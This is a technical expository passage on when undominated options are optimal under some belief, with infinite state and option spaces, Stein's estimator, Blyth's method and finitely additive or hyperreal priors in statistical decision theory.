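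| Option | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second tool | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Safe payment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The better tool yields at least 0.75 at every p, so someone who knows p never takes the payment. But no mixture of the tools dominates the payment, because a mixture with weight λ on the first tool yields λ at p = 0 and 1 − λ at p = 1, and one of these is at most 0.5.

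The values of p form a convex, compact set and the payoffs are continuous in p, so only linearity is missing. Each tool yields 0.75 at p = 0.5, but its payoffs at the two endpoints average 0.5.

The designer can restore linearity by treating each value of p as a separate state and a belief as a probability distribution over those values. The problem then has infinitely many states. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each tool has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the payment is best.

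### Finitely many options and infinitely many states

Cheng and Börgers' result on unique optimality is one part of a theorem that covers this case. The theorem makes the same assumptions of finitely many options, convexity and linearity. It applies them to "situations", meaning anything that fixes the decision maker's ranking of the options, such as a belief or a utility function.

A situation is *interior* if one can start there and move a little way directly away from any other situation without leaving the set. With finitely many states, a belief is interior exactly when it gives every state positive probability.

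| If an option is… | then it is… | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| not strictly dominated | best, possibly tied, in some situation | compact set, continuous payoffs |
| not weakly dominated | best, possibly tied, in some situation | none |
| not weakly dominated | best, possibly tied, in some interior situation | finite dimension |
| neither weakly dominated nor redundant | uniquely optimal in some situation | none |

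The converses need neither extra condition, but one is false, because an option that is best in some situation may still be weakly dominated, as W was in the opening section.

Deleting options one at a time relies only on the result about unique optimality, so it still produces the smallest safe list from a finite list of options, however many states there are. It is harder to do when there are infinitely many states, because the linear program that tests each option has a constraint for each state.

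The earlier choice between a payment and two machines illustrates the theorem. The machines keep working from one step to the next with probabilities p and 1 − p. Suppose the payment is 1.8 instead of 5. Choosing between the machines with a fair coin yields the least at p = 0.5, and that minimum is about 1.82, so the coin flip strictly dominates the payment. If the payment is 1.9, no mixture dominates it, and the payment is the best option for a designer who is certain that p is 0.5.

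This problem meets the compactness condition because p ranges over an interval that includes its endpoints. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* that the set of beliefs is compact exactly when the set of states is.

Fishburn's method still needs only one dimension for each rival option, even though there are infinitely many states. However complicated a belief over p is, it affects the test of the payment only through the expected advantage of each of the two machines over the payment. These are two numbers, so the separation still takes place in the plane.

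The classical proof instead plots payoff vectors, with one axis per state. Cheng and Börgers note that it can still use finite-dimensional separation if every situation is an average of finitely many situations. Otherwise, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional separation theorem.

### When the set of situations lacks a limit

In an appendix, Cheng and Börgers show why the result on strict dominance needs compactness. The example has three policies, P, Q and Z, and each situation is a pair of numbers (y₁, y₂). In that situation, the value of P is y₁, the value of Q is y₂ and the value of Z is 0. The set of situations contains every pair in which neither number exceeds 1 and the sum is positive. It also contains the pairs that sum to 0 with −1 ≤ y₁ < 0.

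On a graph, this is a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The set includes the half of the long edge from (−1, 1) up to but not including (0, 0), and excludes the rest of that edge.

Z is never best, because P or Q has a positive payoff in every situation. But no mixture of P and Q strictly dominates Z:

- With more than half the weight on P, the mixture has a negative payoff at (−1, 1). For a weight of 0.6, the payoff there is −0.2.
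- With less than half the weight on P, it has a negative payoff close to (1, −1). For a weight of 0.4, the payoff at (1, −0.9) is −0.14.
- With equal weights, it pays exactly 0 along the half of the edge that belongs to the set.

The even mixture pays (y₁ + y₂)/2, which is never negative and is positive away from the edge, so it weakly dominates Z.

The example depends on the set including exactly half of the edge. If the set included the whole edge, it would contain (0, 0), where Z ties for best. If it included none of the edge, the even mixture would have a positive payoff everywhere and would strictly dominate Z.

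An infinite list of states can produce the same gap. Let Z again have value 0 in every state, and let the other two policies have the following values.

| Policy | State 0 | State n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | −1 + 1/n |

The payoffs of P and Q sum to 0 in state 0 and to 1/n in state n. If the designer is certain of state 0, Q has an expected payoff of 1. Otherwise, the expected payoffs of P and Q have a positive sum, so at least one is positive. Z is therefore never best. A mixture pays more than Z in state 0 only if it puts less than half its weight on P, but it then pays less than Z in state n for large enough n. The even mixture only weakly dominates Z, because the two pay the same in state 0.

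Adding the missing limit state, in which P's payoff is 1 and Q's is −1, removes the counterexample. When that state and state 0 are equally likely, all three policies have an expected payoff of 0, so Z ties for best. The payoffs in the limit state must be the ones that the list approaches. If P and Q both had a payoff of 1 there, Z would still never be best and would still not be strictly dominated, which is why the theorem requires continuous payoffs as well as compactness.

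The minimax proof fails here because it assumes that there is a smallest advantage for Z's best rival across all beliefs. If state 0 and state n are equally likely, P has an expected payoff of 0 and Q has 1/(2n). As n grows, Q's advantage approaches zero but never reaches it. Statisticians face a similar problem when a parameter has no upper limit, and they often handle it with limits of priors.

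A designer with these three policies can still safely discard Z, since P or Q is better at every belief. The designer would discover this by testing for weak dominance, but not by testing for strict dominance alone.

### Unknown utility functions

A designer may know that more of something is better without knowing how much better. Cheng and Börgers treat each possible utility function as a situation and each option as a lottery over money. One of their examples has prizes of 0, 1 and 2 dollars.

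| Lottery | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2/3 first, 1/3 second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

We can set the utility of 0 dollars to 0 and that of 2 dollars to 1, and write m for the utility of 1 dollar, which lies between 0 and 1. The third lottery then has an expected utility of 2/9 + m/3. The mixture's is 1/3 + m/3, which is 1/9 higher for every m.

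Neither lottery in the mixture does this alone. If only the top prize matters (m = 0), the second lottery is worth 0 and the third is worth 2/9. If any prize is as good as the top one (m = 1), the first lottery is worth 1/2 and the third is worth 5/9. Economists say that the mixture *first-order stochastically dominates* the third lottery, meaning it is at least as good for every utility function that never decreases with money.

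If the designer also knows that an extra dollar matters less as the total grows, m is at least 1/2. The second lottery then dominates the third on its own, since it is better whenever m is above 1/3.

With three prizes, the two columns m = 0 and m = 1 cover all these utility functions, because every other one is an average of the two. Cheng and Börgers do not fix the scale in this way, so their set includes utility functions that value every prize equally. All lotteries tie under such a function, so none is strictly dominated and each is best in some situation. The result on strict dominance therefore holds trivially.

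Now let the prize be any amount from 0 to 2 dollars, and let the situations be all continuous utility functions that never decrease and take values between 0 and 1. No finite list of numbers describes every such function. The set is also not compact, as the functions (q/2)^(1/n) show, where q is the prize. For a prize of 2 cents, the utility is 0.01 when n is 1, about 0.63 when n is 10 and about 0.95 when n is 100. As n grows, the functions approach one that gives 0 for no prize and 1 for any prize, however small. That function is not continuous at zero, so it is not in the set.

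The set also has no interior. Take u(q) = q/2, a straight line, and let v be a utility function shaped like a cube root around 1 dollar:

v(q) = (1 + ∛(q − 1))/2.

Between 1 dollar and 1.001 dollars, u rises by 0.0005 and v by 0.05, a hundred times as much. Moving from u directly away from v gives (1 + β)u − βv for some small positive β. If β is 0.02, this function falls by about 0.0005 over the interval, so it is outside the set, whose functions never decrease. With a smaller β, the function still falls over a narrower interval, because v is infinitely steep at 1 dollar. Cheng and Börgers show that every function in the set has the same problem at some prize, using the fact that a function that never decreases has a finite slope almost everywhere.

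Therefore, no lottery is best for an interior utility function, whether or not it is weakly dominated. The results on strict dominance and on weak dominance without an interior are still trivial because the set includes constant functions. Only the result on unique optimality is informative. Given finitely many lotteries, one is uniquely optimal for some utility function in the set exactly when no mixture of the others is at least as good for every function in the set. The same conclusions hold if the designer considers only risk-averse utility functions.

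Cheng and Börgers apply the theorem in the same way to choosing what to measure before knowing which decision it will inform. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely hypotheses is true. Each of three tests reveals whether one particular hypothesis is true. A fourth test identifies the true hypothesis with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves two that are equally likely.

For each of the first three tests, there is some decision for which the fourth is more useful. For example, the fourth test sometimes shows that the second hypothesis is true, which the test for the first hypothesis never does. But running one of the first three tests, chosen at random, identifies the true hypothesis with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves two equally likely ones. So for any later decision, at least one of those three tests is at least as useful as the fourth.

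### Weak dominance and cautious beliefs

In finite problems, a cautious belief gives every state positive probability. If the states are all the numbers from 0 to 1, no belief can do this. One alternative is to call a belief cautious if it gives positive probability to every interval of states, as the uniform distribution does.

Under this definition, a weakly dominated option can tie for best under a cautious belief. Suppose one option has value 1 in state 0 and value 0 in every other state, while another has value 0 in every state. The first weakly dominates the second by the usual definition, but the two tie under the uniform distribution, which gives state 0 probability zero.

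In *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016) consider two ways to extend weak dominance to infinitely many states. Both require one option to be at least as good as the other in every state. The topological version also requires it to be strictly better on an open set of states, such as a short interval, while the preference-based version requires this on a set of states that the decision maker does not treat as irrelevant.

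The decision maker has an ordered list of beliefs and uses each later belief only to break ties left by the earlier ones. If the list is the uniform distribution followed by certainty of state 0, the option that yields 1 in state 0 dominates the other option under the preference-based definition but not under the topological one. With finitely many states, both definitions agree with the usual one if each state has positive probability under at least one belief on the list.

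The choice of definition affects which options a cautious person might still pick, but deleting a single option is safe under all the definitions, because the mixture that replaces it is never worse.

### Infinitely many options

Let option n pay 1 − 1/n in every state, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The payoffs are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so each option is worse than the next in every state. Every option is therefore strictly dominated, and deleting all dominated options leaves none to choose from.

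The equivalence theorem still holds here, because no option is best at any belief. But each deletion depends on another option that the designer also deletes. In a finite list, the chain of replacements ends at an option that survives, but here it never ends. The designer could keep only the even-numbered options, since each odd-numbered one has a better even-numbered one after it. The same reasoning also justifies keeping only every fourth option, or every hundredth. Any infinite selection is safe, but there is no smallest safe list. If a small loss is acceptable, the designer can keep option 100 alone and lose less than 0.01.

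An agent that decides when to stop can face this problem. Suppose it earns 1 − 1/n if it stops at step n and nothing if it never stops. Without discounting, stopping one step later is always better, but never stopping ties with stopping at step 1 as the worst policy. If a reward at step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, stopping at step 4 is best and yields about 0.49.

More generally, discounting lets a finite list approximate all policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 1/2, two policies that agree for the first ten steps differ in value by at most about 0.002 in any model. With finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many deterministic plans for ten steps.

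Several papers extend the theorem to infinite sets of options. Zimper assumes all players' strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in the opponents' choices. He treats each strategy as a function from the opponents' choices to payoffs. He then uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, an infinite-dimensional relative of the separating hyperplane theorem, to separate an undominated strategy's function from all functions that lie below some mixture's function. Because the set of opponents' choices is compact, he can use a further theorem to represent the separating direction as a probability distribution, which is the required belief.

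Battigalli and colleagues assume compactness only for the states. The options can form any separable metric space, a mild condition that every countable list satisfies, and payoffs must be bounded and continuous in the option and in the state. Their proof uses Maurice Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem, which requires compactness on only one side. Each dominating mixture contains finitely many options, so a designer could write it down. If there are finitely many states, their theorem covers the options that pay 1 − 1/n, so the equivalence alone does not make deletion safe.

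Deleting every strictly dominated option is safe if the set of options is also compact and payoffs are still continuous. Each belief then has at least one best option, and no mixture strictly dominates an option that is best under some belief. Adding an option with a payoff of 1 in every state would make the list in the example compact, and that option would be the only one left after the deletion.

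In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Zoble (2025) adapts Pearce's equilibrium argument to compact sets with continuous payoffs and notes that the equivalence can fail for infinite games. If the sets are not compact, players may still have strategies to delete after infinitely many rounds of deletion. Shah's *Either/Or* proves versions of the results on strict and weak dominance in which options and states belong to abstract vector spaces.

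Cheng and Börgers point out that none of the extensions by Zimper, Battigalli and colleagues, and Shah covers unique optimality. The result on unique optimality can fail with infinitely many options, even if they form a compact set and there are only two states. Let S yield 0 in L and 2 in R. For every number t from 0 to 0.5, let option C(t) yield 1 + t in L and 1 − t − t² in R, so C(0) yields 1 in both.

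C(0) is never uniquely optimal. S is better than C(0) if the probability of L is below 0.5, and the two tie at exactly 0.5. Above 0.5, C(t) is better than C(0) for a small enough t. For example, when the probability is 0.6, C(0.1) has an expected payoff of 1.016.

But C(0) is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. Its payoffs in the two states sum to 2, as do those of S, while those of every other option sum to less. So the only mixture of other options that could do at least as well as C(0) in both states is S alone, but S has a payoff of 0 in L, which is less than C(0)'s. The designer could safely discard C(0), because at every belief some other option is at least as good, but a test based on mixtures would keep it.

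### A set of beliefs that is not convex

The equivalence can fail in a small finite table if the designer treats values and environments as independent, as the earlier example of policy X showed. X only tied for best at the linked belief considered there, whereas the hedge in the next table is uniquely optimal at a linked belief. The table again has two value functions, v1 and v2, and two environments, e1 and e2.

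| Policy | v1 and e1 | v1 and e2 | v2 and e1 | v2 and e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Second bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If v1 with e1 and v2 with e2 each have probability 1/2, the hedge's expected payoff is 4.5. Each bet's is 4 and the safe policy's is 3, so the hedge is uniquely optimal, and no mixture dominates it or matches it in every state.

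Now suppose the designer treats values and environments as independent, giving v1 probability a and e1 probability b. The first bet has an expected payoff of 8ab, the second 8(1 − a)(1 − b), and the hedge 4.5[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]. If a and b are both 1/2, the hedge's expected payoff is 2.25, which is more than the 2 from either bet but less than the 3 from the safe policy.

No other choice of a and b makes the hedge best. The hedge does at least as well as both bets only if neither of the two combinations it pays on is more than 9/7 times as likely as the other. By the argument used earlier for the two-letter code, the square roots of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) sum to at most 1. Together, these limits mean the two combinations have a total probability of at most about 0.502. The hedge's expected payoff is then at most about 2.26, so the safe policy is better.

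A designer who insists on independence can therefore discard the hedge, but the dominance test keeps it. The hedge is better than the alternatives by 0.5 at the linked belief, so small changes in the payoffs would not remove the problem.

Refining the dominance test cannot fix this, because certainty of any one column counts as an independent belief. A mixture that beats a policy under every independent belief therefore also beats it in every column. The designer has to search over a and b directly to find out whether the hedge is ever best under independence.

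A designer can also arrive at the linked belief by averaging advisers' beliefs, without any theory that connects values to environments. Suppose one adviser is certain of v1 and e1, another is certain of v2 and e2, and the designer thinks each equally likely to be right. Values and environments are independent in each adviser's belief, but the designer's average is the linked belief at which the hedge is uniquely optimal.

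## Evidence from statistical estimation

In statistics, an estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity, called a parameter. An estimator is a policy because it specifies an action, the guess, for every possible observation. The parameter is the state. A parameter such as a mean can usually take any real value, so most estimation problems have infinitely many states. Statisticians have studied these problems since the 1940s and can often write down an estimator's expected payoff in every state, which makes estimation the best-studied infinite case.

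Statisticians count losses instead of payoffs, so lower numbers are better. Their terms correspond to the ones used so far as follows.

| In statistics | In the earlier sections |
|---|---|
| estimator, or decision procedure | policy |
| parameter value | state |
| risk (expected loss at one parameter value) | expected payoff in one state, with the sign reversed |
| prior | belief |
| Bayes procedure (lowest average risk under some prior) | potentially optimal policy |
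| admissible procedure | policy that is not weakly dominated |

Admissibility is defined by comparing a procedure with one rival at a time, but the rivals include randomised procedures, so the definition takes mixtures into account. Under squared error, where the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the true value θ, randomising does not help. For example, using a fair coin to choose between guesses of 0 and 2 gives an expected loss of (θ − 1)² + 1, which is always 1 more than the loss from guessing 1.

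### Complete classes

Wald's complete class theorem is simplest when the parameter has finitely many possible values. Each procedure can then be represented by a point whose coordinates are its risks at those values. Suppose that no risk is negative and that the set of points for all procedures, including randomised ones, is closed. Then every procedure that is not Bayes is weakly dominated by one that is.

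In *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, Duanmu and Roy (2021) call a procedure *extended admissible* if no rival beats it by at least some fixed positive margin at every parameter value. They start from the fact that, with finitely many parameter values and finite risks, a procedure is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes. This is the equivalence theorem for finite problems in statistical terms, because with finitely many states a strictly dominated option loses by at least some fixed margin.

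The complete class theorem assumes that the set of risks is closed. If it isn't, there may be no Bayes procedures, as in the earlier example where option n has value 1 − 1/n.

A similar theorem holds for infinitely many parameter values if the parameter space is compact. The version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) also requires every risk to be continuous in the parameter and the set of risk functions to be closed from below. Under these conditions, for any procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher at any parameter value. As *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) outlines, the idea behind such proofs is to use compactness and continuity to approximate the problem by a finite zero-sum game.

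Without compactness, there may be no belief under which an admissible procedure is best. In one example, a coin lands heads with an unknown probability t, which is above 0 and at most 1. A statistician sees one toss and guesses t, and the loss is squared error. The estimator that always guesses 0 is such a procedure, simplified from an example in the 2016 preprint of Duanmu and Roy's paper.

- *It is admissible.* Its risk is t², which approaches 0 as t does. An estimator that guesses a positive number after tails has a risk that stays above some positive number as t approaches 0. One that guesses 0 after tails and b after heads has a risk higher by tb(b − 2t), which is positive when t is below b/2.
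- *It is not Bayes.* Under any belief, the best guess after seeing the toss is the average of t under the updated belief. Every possible t is positive, so the average is too.

Statisticians have widened the idea of a Bayes procedure to include such cases. A procedure is *extended Bayes* if, for every positive ε, its average risk under some belief is within ε of the lowest possible under that belief. Always guessing 0 qualifies, because someone certain that t is 0.001 expects a loss of only 0.000001. Another extension allows limits of Bayes procedures. For a broad class of problems with a strictly convex loss, every admissible procedure is such a limit, a result that Duanmu and Roy trace from Wald through Lucien Le Cam to Lawrence Brown. A third extension allows *improper priors*, weights on parameter values, with an infinite total.

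These theorems narrow the search for admissible procedures, but a limit of Bayes procedures need not be admissible. The statistician Charles Stein found the best-known counterexample.

### Stein's example

Suppose a statistician has one measurement of each of p unknown means θ₁, …, θₚ. The measurements X₁, …, Xₚ are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The loss is the sum of the p squared errors. The obvious estimator is X, the vector of measurements. Each measurement has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk of X is p whatever the means are.

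X is a limit of Bayes estimators. If the statistician believes each mean is normally distributed around 0 with variance K², the best estimate is K²/(K² + 1) times X. For K = 10 the factor is about 0.99, and it tends to 1 as K grows. This estimator's risk, averaged over the belief, is pK²/(K² + 1), so the excess risk of X is p/(K² + 1). The excess tends to 0 as K grows, so X is also extended Bayes.

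When p is 3 or more, however, the James–Stein estimator has a lower risk than X for every possible vector of means. Writing |X|² for the sum of the squared measurements, it is

(1 − (p − 2)/|X|²) X.

It shrinks all the measurements towards 0 by the same proportion, and shrinks them more when they are small overall.

We can find its risk by considering every estimator of the form X − cX/|X|², where c is a constant. Expanding the square gives a total loss of

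|X − θ|² − 2c (X − θ)·X/|X|² + c²/|X|².

The first term has expected value p. The middle term requires Stein's lemma. If Z is normal with mean μ and variance 1, then E[(Z − μ)h(Z)] = E[h′(Z)] for any smooth function h that does not grow too fast. The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density at z is −(z − μ) times the density.

We apply the lemma to each coordinate with h equal to Xᵢ/|X|², holding the other coordinates fixed. Its derivative is 1/|X|² − 2Xᵢ²/|X|⁴. Adding these over the p coordinates gives p/|X|² − 2/|X|², or (p − 2)/|X|². The risk is therefore

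p − [2c(p − 2) − c²] E[1/|X|²].

The bracket is largest at c = p − 2, which gives the James–Stein estimator a risk of

p − (p − 2)² E[1/|X|²].

When p is 3 or more, the expectation is finite and positive whatever the means are, so the risk is always below p. When p is 2, the best c is 0, which leaves X unchanged.

If all the means are 0, then (X − θ)·X/|X|² is always 1. Stein's lemma gives its expected value as (p − 2)E[1/|X|²], so E[1/|X|²] = 1/(p − 2). For p = 10, the James–Stein estimator's risk is therefore 10 − 64/8 = 2, compared with 10 for X. The improvement shrinks as the means move away from 0: the risk is about 6.2 if all ten means are 1, and about 9.94 if they are all 10.

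The James–Stein estimator therefore beats X in every state, but not by any fixed margin. X is strictly dominated and still extended admissible, which is impossible with finitely many states. By the easy direction of the equivalence theorem, X is not best under any belief, although it is the limit of estimators that are each best under some belief.

The diffuse beliefs do not reveal this because, under them, no estimator can improve on X by much on average. If the means have variance K², each measurement has variance K² + 1 once uncertainty about the means is included, and the average of 1/|X|² is 1/[(p − 2)(K² + 1)]. The James–Stein estimator then improves on X by (p − 2)/(K² + 1) on average, while the best estimator for that belief improves on it by p/(K² + 1). Both improvements tend to 0 as K grows, but with p = 10 the James–Stein estimator achieves 80% of the possible improvement at every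 K, without using K.

An option that is best in the limit of ever more diffuse beliefs can therefore still be dominated. A designer who derives a policy from such a limit has to compare it with other policies directly.

The result also depends on adding up the errors. The p means may be unrelated, and the estimator can be less accurate for one of them even when it reduces the total error. Someone who cares about only one mean has no reason to replace its measurement with the James–Stein estimate.

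The James–Stein estimator is itself dominated. When |X|² is below p − 2, its shrinkage factor is negative, so the estimator reverses the sign of every measurement. With ten means all equal to 0, this happens about 37% of the time. Replacing the negative factor with 0 lowers the risk whatever the means are. Among vectors X of a given length, those that point towards the true means are more likely than their opposites, so 0 is a better guess on average than a reversed X.

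This *positive-part* estimator is also inadmissible. Every admissible estimator in this problem is Bayes for some prior, possibly an improper one, and is therefore a smooth function of the data, but the positive-part estimator has a kink where its factor reaches 0. A statistician can still safely discard X in favour of the James–Stein estimator, since any estimator that dominates the James–Stein estimator also dominates X.

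### Blyth's method

For one or two means, X is admissible. Proofs of such results usually use a method based on a theorem of Colin Blyth. The method also uses a sequence of beliefs, but compares how fast the excess risk vanishes with how fast the probability of any fixed region shrinks.

Suppose some estimator dominates X and has a lower risk at the point θ₀. In this problem risks are continuous, so the rival must be better by at least some positive amount g throughout a small ball B around θ₀. Under a belief π, its average risk is then lower than that of X by at least g × π(B), and the excess risk of X is at least as large. If we can find a sequence of beliefs for which

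(excess risk of X) / π(B) → 0

for every ball B, no such g can exist and X is admissible.

For the normal beliefs used above, the excess risk is p/(K² + 1), and the probability of a fixed ball shrinks in proportion to 1/Kᵖ. The table gives the ratio for the ball of radius 1 around 0.

| Number of means | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 112 | 1,128 |

The ratio tends to 0 when there is one mean to estimate, which proves that X is admissible in that case. It grows when there are three means, and no other sequence of beliefs could prove X admissible there, because X is dominated.

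With two means, the ratio converges to 4. The method needs it to converge to zero, so these beliefs cannot prove the result, although Duanmu and Roy's preprint uses them for the two-dimensional case as well. The preprint's conclusion is still correct, but proving it requires beliefs that spread out in a different way. David Schrittesser, a logician, uses the case of two means in his slides as an example of an estimator that is admissible but not Bayes.

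Brown explained why the change comes at three dimensions by linking the problem to Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle. X is admissible exactly when the particle is certain to keep returning close to its starting point, which is true in one or two dimensions but not in three or more.

Unless every admissible procedure has a proof of this kind, failure to find a suitable sequence does not show that a procedure is dominated. Stein came close to settling whether every admissible procedure has one in 1955, using a similar condition. A procedure is admissible if, for every parameter value and every positive ε, some belief gives that value positive probability and keeps the procedure's excess risk to at most ε times that probability. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, explain that the converse needs regularity conditions,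 including a form of compactness for the set of procedures. Under those conditions, every admissible procedure has a proof by Blyth's method, but it was not known whether this holds in general.

### Finitely additive beliefs

One way to restore an exact equivalence is to allow more beliefs. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*: for any infinite list of events, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A *finitely additive* belief only has to satisfy this for finite lists. It can therefore give probability 0 to each whole number and probability 1 to the set of all whole numbers, which no ordinary belief can do.

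Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, proved that if the loss is bounded and the set of procedures is convex, a procedure is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. A procedure derived from an improper prior can fail to be extended admissible, because its expected loss can exceed a rival's by a fixed margin at every parameter value.

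The theorem covers the earlier example in which Z always pays 0, P pays −1 in state 0 and 1 elsewhere, and Q pays 1 in state 0 and −1 + 1/n in state n. A finitely additive belief can give state 0 probability 1/2 and spread the other half over the remaining states so that each has probability 0. For any positive number, only finitely many states have 1/n above it, and together those states have probability 0, so the 1/n term adds nothing to Q's expected payoff. P and Q then both have an expected payoff of 0, so Z ties for best. Z does not tie for best under any ordinary belief.

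However, being Bayes for a finitely additive prior does not guarantee admissibility, because the even mixture of P and Q still weakly dominates Z.

In Stein's example, some finitely additive beliefs even give X the same average loss as the James–Stein estimator, which beats X in every state. Suppose a belief gives probability 0 to every bounded region of possible means. The James–Stein estimator's advantage over X approaches 0 as the mean moves farther from 0, so its average advantage under this belief is 0.

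*What finite additivity can add to decision theory* gives a more general theorem with the same consequence. A procedure is *minimax* if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk. For any loss that is bounded below, there is a single finitely additive prior under which every minimax procedure is Bayes. X and the James–Stein estimator are both minimax, because neither has a risk above p and every estimator has a worst-case risk of at least p. Both are therefore Bayes under the same prior, although the James–Stein estimator always has lower risk than X.

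The usual way to compute a Bayes procedure is to update the prior on the data and choose the best action under the result, called the posterior. But a posterior may not exist when the prior is finitely additive. *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives an example that uses an ordinary statistical model. The method is still practical in some problems. In their 1978 paper, Heath and Sudderth calculate posteriors for a class that includes translation problems, in which changing the parameter shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape.

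### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy keep the usual rules of probability but use a larger set of numbers, the *hyperreals*. These contain the real numbers along with *infinitesimals*, which include positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. They also contain infinite numbers, such as 1 divided by a positive infinitesimal. By the *transfer principle*, any true statement about the real numbers that can be written in a certain formal language also holds, once translated, for the hyperreals, so the usual algebra still works.

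Their main theorem concerns procedures with finite risks. Such a procedure is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior with hyperreal probabilities, no ordinary procedure has an average risk lower than its own by more than an infinitesimal. The ordinary procedures include mixtures of finitely many procedures. The theorem does not require a bounded loss or a compact parameter space.

Duanmu and Roy follow the classical proof for finite problems. They place all ordinary parameter values inside a *hyperfinite* set, which is infinite but obeys the formal rules for finite sets. They then represent each procedure as a list of risks, one for each member of that set. The transfer principle gives a separating hyperplane, whose weights, scaled to sum to 1, form the prior.

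In Stein's example, such a prior is normal with an infinite K. The excess risk of X is p/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal whatever the number of means p. X therefore passes the test even when p is 3 or more, where the James–Stein estimator strictly dominates it. X is extended admissible, so the theorem is correct, but a designer cannot use the theorem to show that an option is undominated.

Duanmu and colleagues deal with admissibility itself. Let the set of procedures be convex. Then a procedure is admissible if and only if some hyperreal prior satisfies two conditions:

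- it gives every ordinary parameter value positive probability, which may be infinitesimal;
- no ordinary procedure has a lower average risk under it, even by an infinitesimal.

One direction holds for the same reason as it does for cautious beliefs in finite problems. A rival that dominated the procedure would have a lower average risk.

The coin from earlier illustrates the other direction. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal, and let the prior put probability 1 − ε² on t = ε and spread the remaining ε² over a hyperfinite set that contains every ordinary value of t. At t = ε, an ordinary estimator that guesses 0 after tails and b after heads has a higher risk than always guessing 0, by about εb². Its total advantage at the other values is at most ε², which is infinitely smaller. An ordinary estimator that guesses a positive number after tails does even worse at t = ε. So always guessing 0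 is better under this prior than every other ordinary estimator. Always guessing ε would be better still, but that is not an ordinary estimator.

If the parameter space is compact and the risks are continuous, Duanmu and Roy can convert the hyperreal prior into an ordinary one by moving its probability to the nearest ordinary values. They use this to prove that, under these conditions, the extended admissible procedures are exactly the Bayes procedures. In the coin example, the ordinary value nearest to ε is 0, which is not a possible value of t, so this method does not produce an ordinary prior.

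*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) restores the minimax equation in the same way. For every statistical decision problem, the lowest worst-case risk equals the largest value that the lowest average risk takes over all hyperreal priors. For bounded risks, finitely additive priors are enough.

Duanmu and colleagues also prove that a hyperreal version of Blyth's method, in which one prior replaces the sequence of priors, works for every admissible procedure. They say in the abstract that Blyth's method is complete, but the theorem covers only the hyperreal version. They say in the introduction that, in problems with bounded risks, admissibility is equivalent to being Bayes under a finitely additive prior. The theorem behind this claim also requires a compact set of procedures and uses a finitely additive form of Stein's condition, which Z does not meet.

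The hyperreal theorems show that a prior exists but give no way to calculate it. Someone who needs a proof can still use an infinitesimal prior as a guide. Duanmu and colleagues apply one to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines the means of two samples from populations with unknown variances. If the samples are the same size, with means of 10 and 13 and sample variances of 1 and 2, the estimator gives the first mean twice the weight of the second, for an estimate of 11.

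Their prior depends on an infinitesimal β and a fixed number α below 1/2. By their calculation, the excess risk is at most a constant times β, while the probability of a typical region is at least a constant times β^(2α). The ratio of excess risk to probability is therefore at most a constant times β^(1 − 2α), which is infinitesimal. Replacing β with ordinary numbers that tend to 0 gives Blyth's original argument. They conclude that the estimator is admissible among a class of unbiased estimators that weight the two means using only the sample variances. It remains an open question whether it is admissible among all estimators.

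The theorem on admissibility also has a version without infinitesimals. For any finite list of rivals and any finite list of parameter values, an admissible procedure is at least as good as every listed rival under some ordinary belief that has finitely many possible values and gives each listed value positive probability. Once the possible values are fixed, one can use a linear program to search for such a belief.

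A procedure that passes this check for one list may still be inadmissible, because the list may leave out another procedure that dominates it. For example, with ten means, multiplying X by 0.5 gives a risk of 2.5 + 0.25|θ|², which is below X's risk of 10 only if |θ|² is below 30. Any other fixed factor below 1 also does worse than X when the means are large enough. X therefore passes against every finite list of such estimators, but fails once the list includes the James–Stein estimator, whose factor depends on the data.

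## Computational experiments on how many policies survive

Dominance is of little use to a designer if almost every policy survives it. According to the theorems, in a known environment every deterministic policy survives if the reward is unrestricted, but as few as two may survive if the reward has one unknown parameter. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers counted the surviving policies in small, randomly generated decision processes. To find the potentially optimal policies without listing every policy, they used a method from research on agents that cannot see what situation they are in.

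### Pruning plans for a hidden situation

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent does not see its situation. After each action it receives an observation that is more likely in some situations than in others, and it uses these observations to update its belief about which situation it is in. A plan for a fixed number of steps specifies the first action and what to do after every possible observation.

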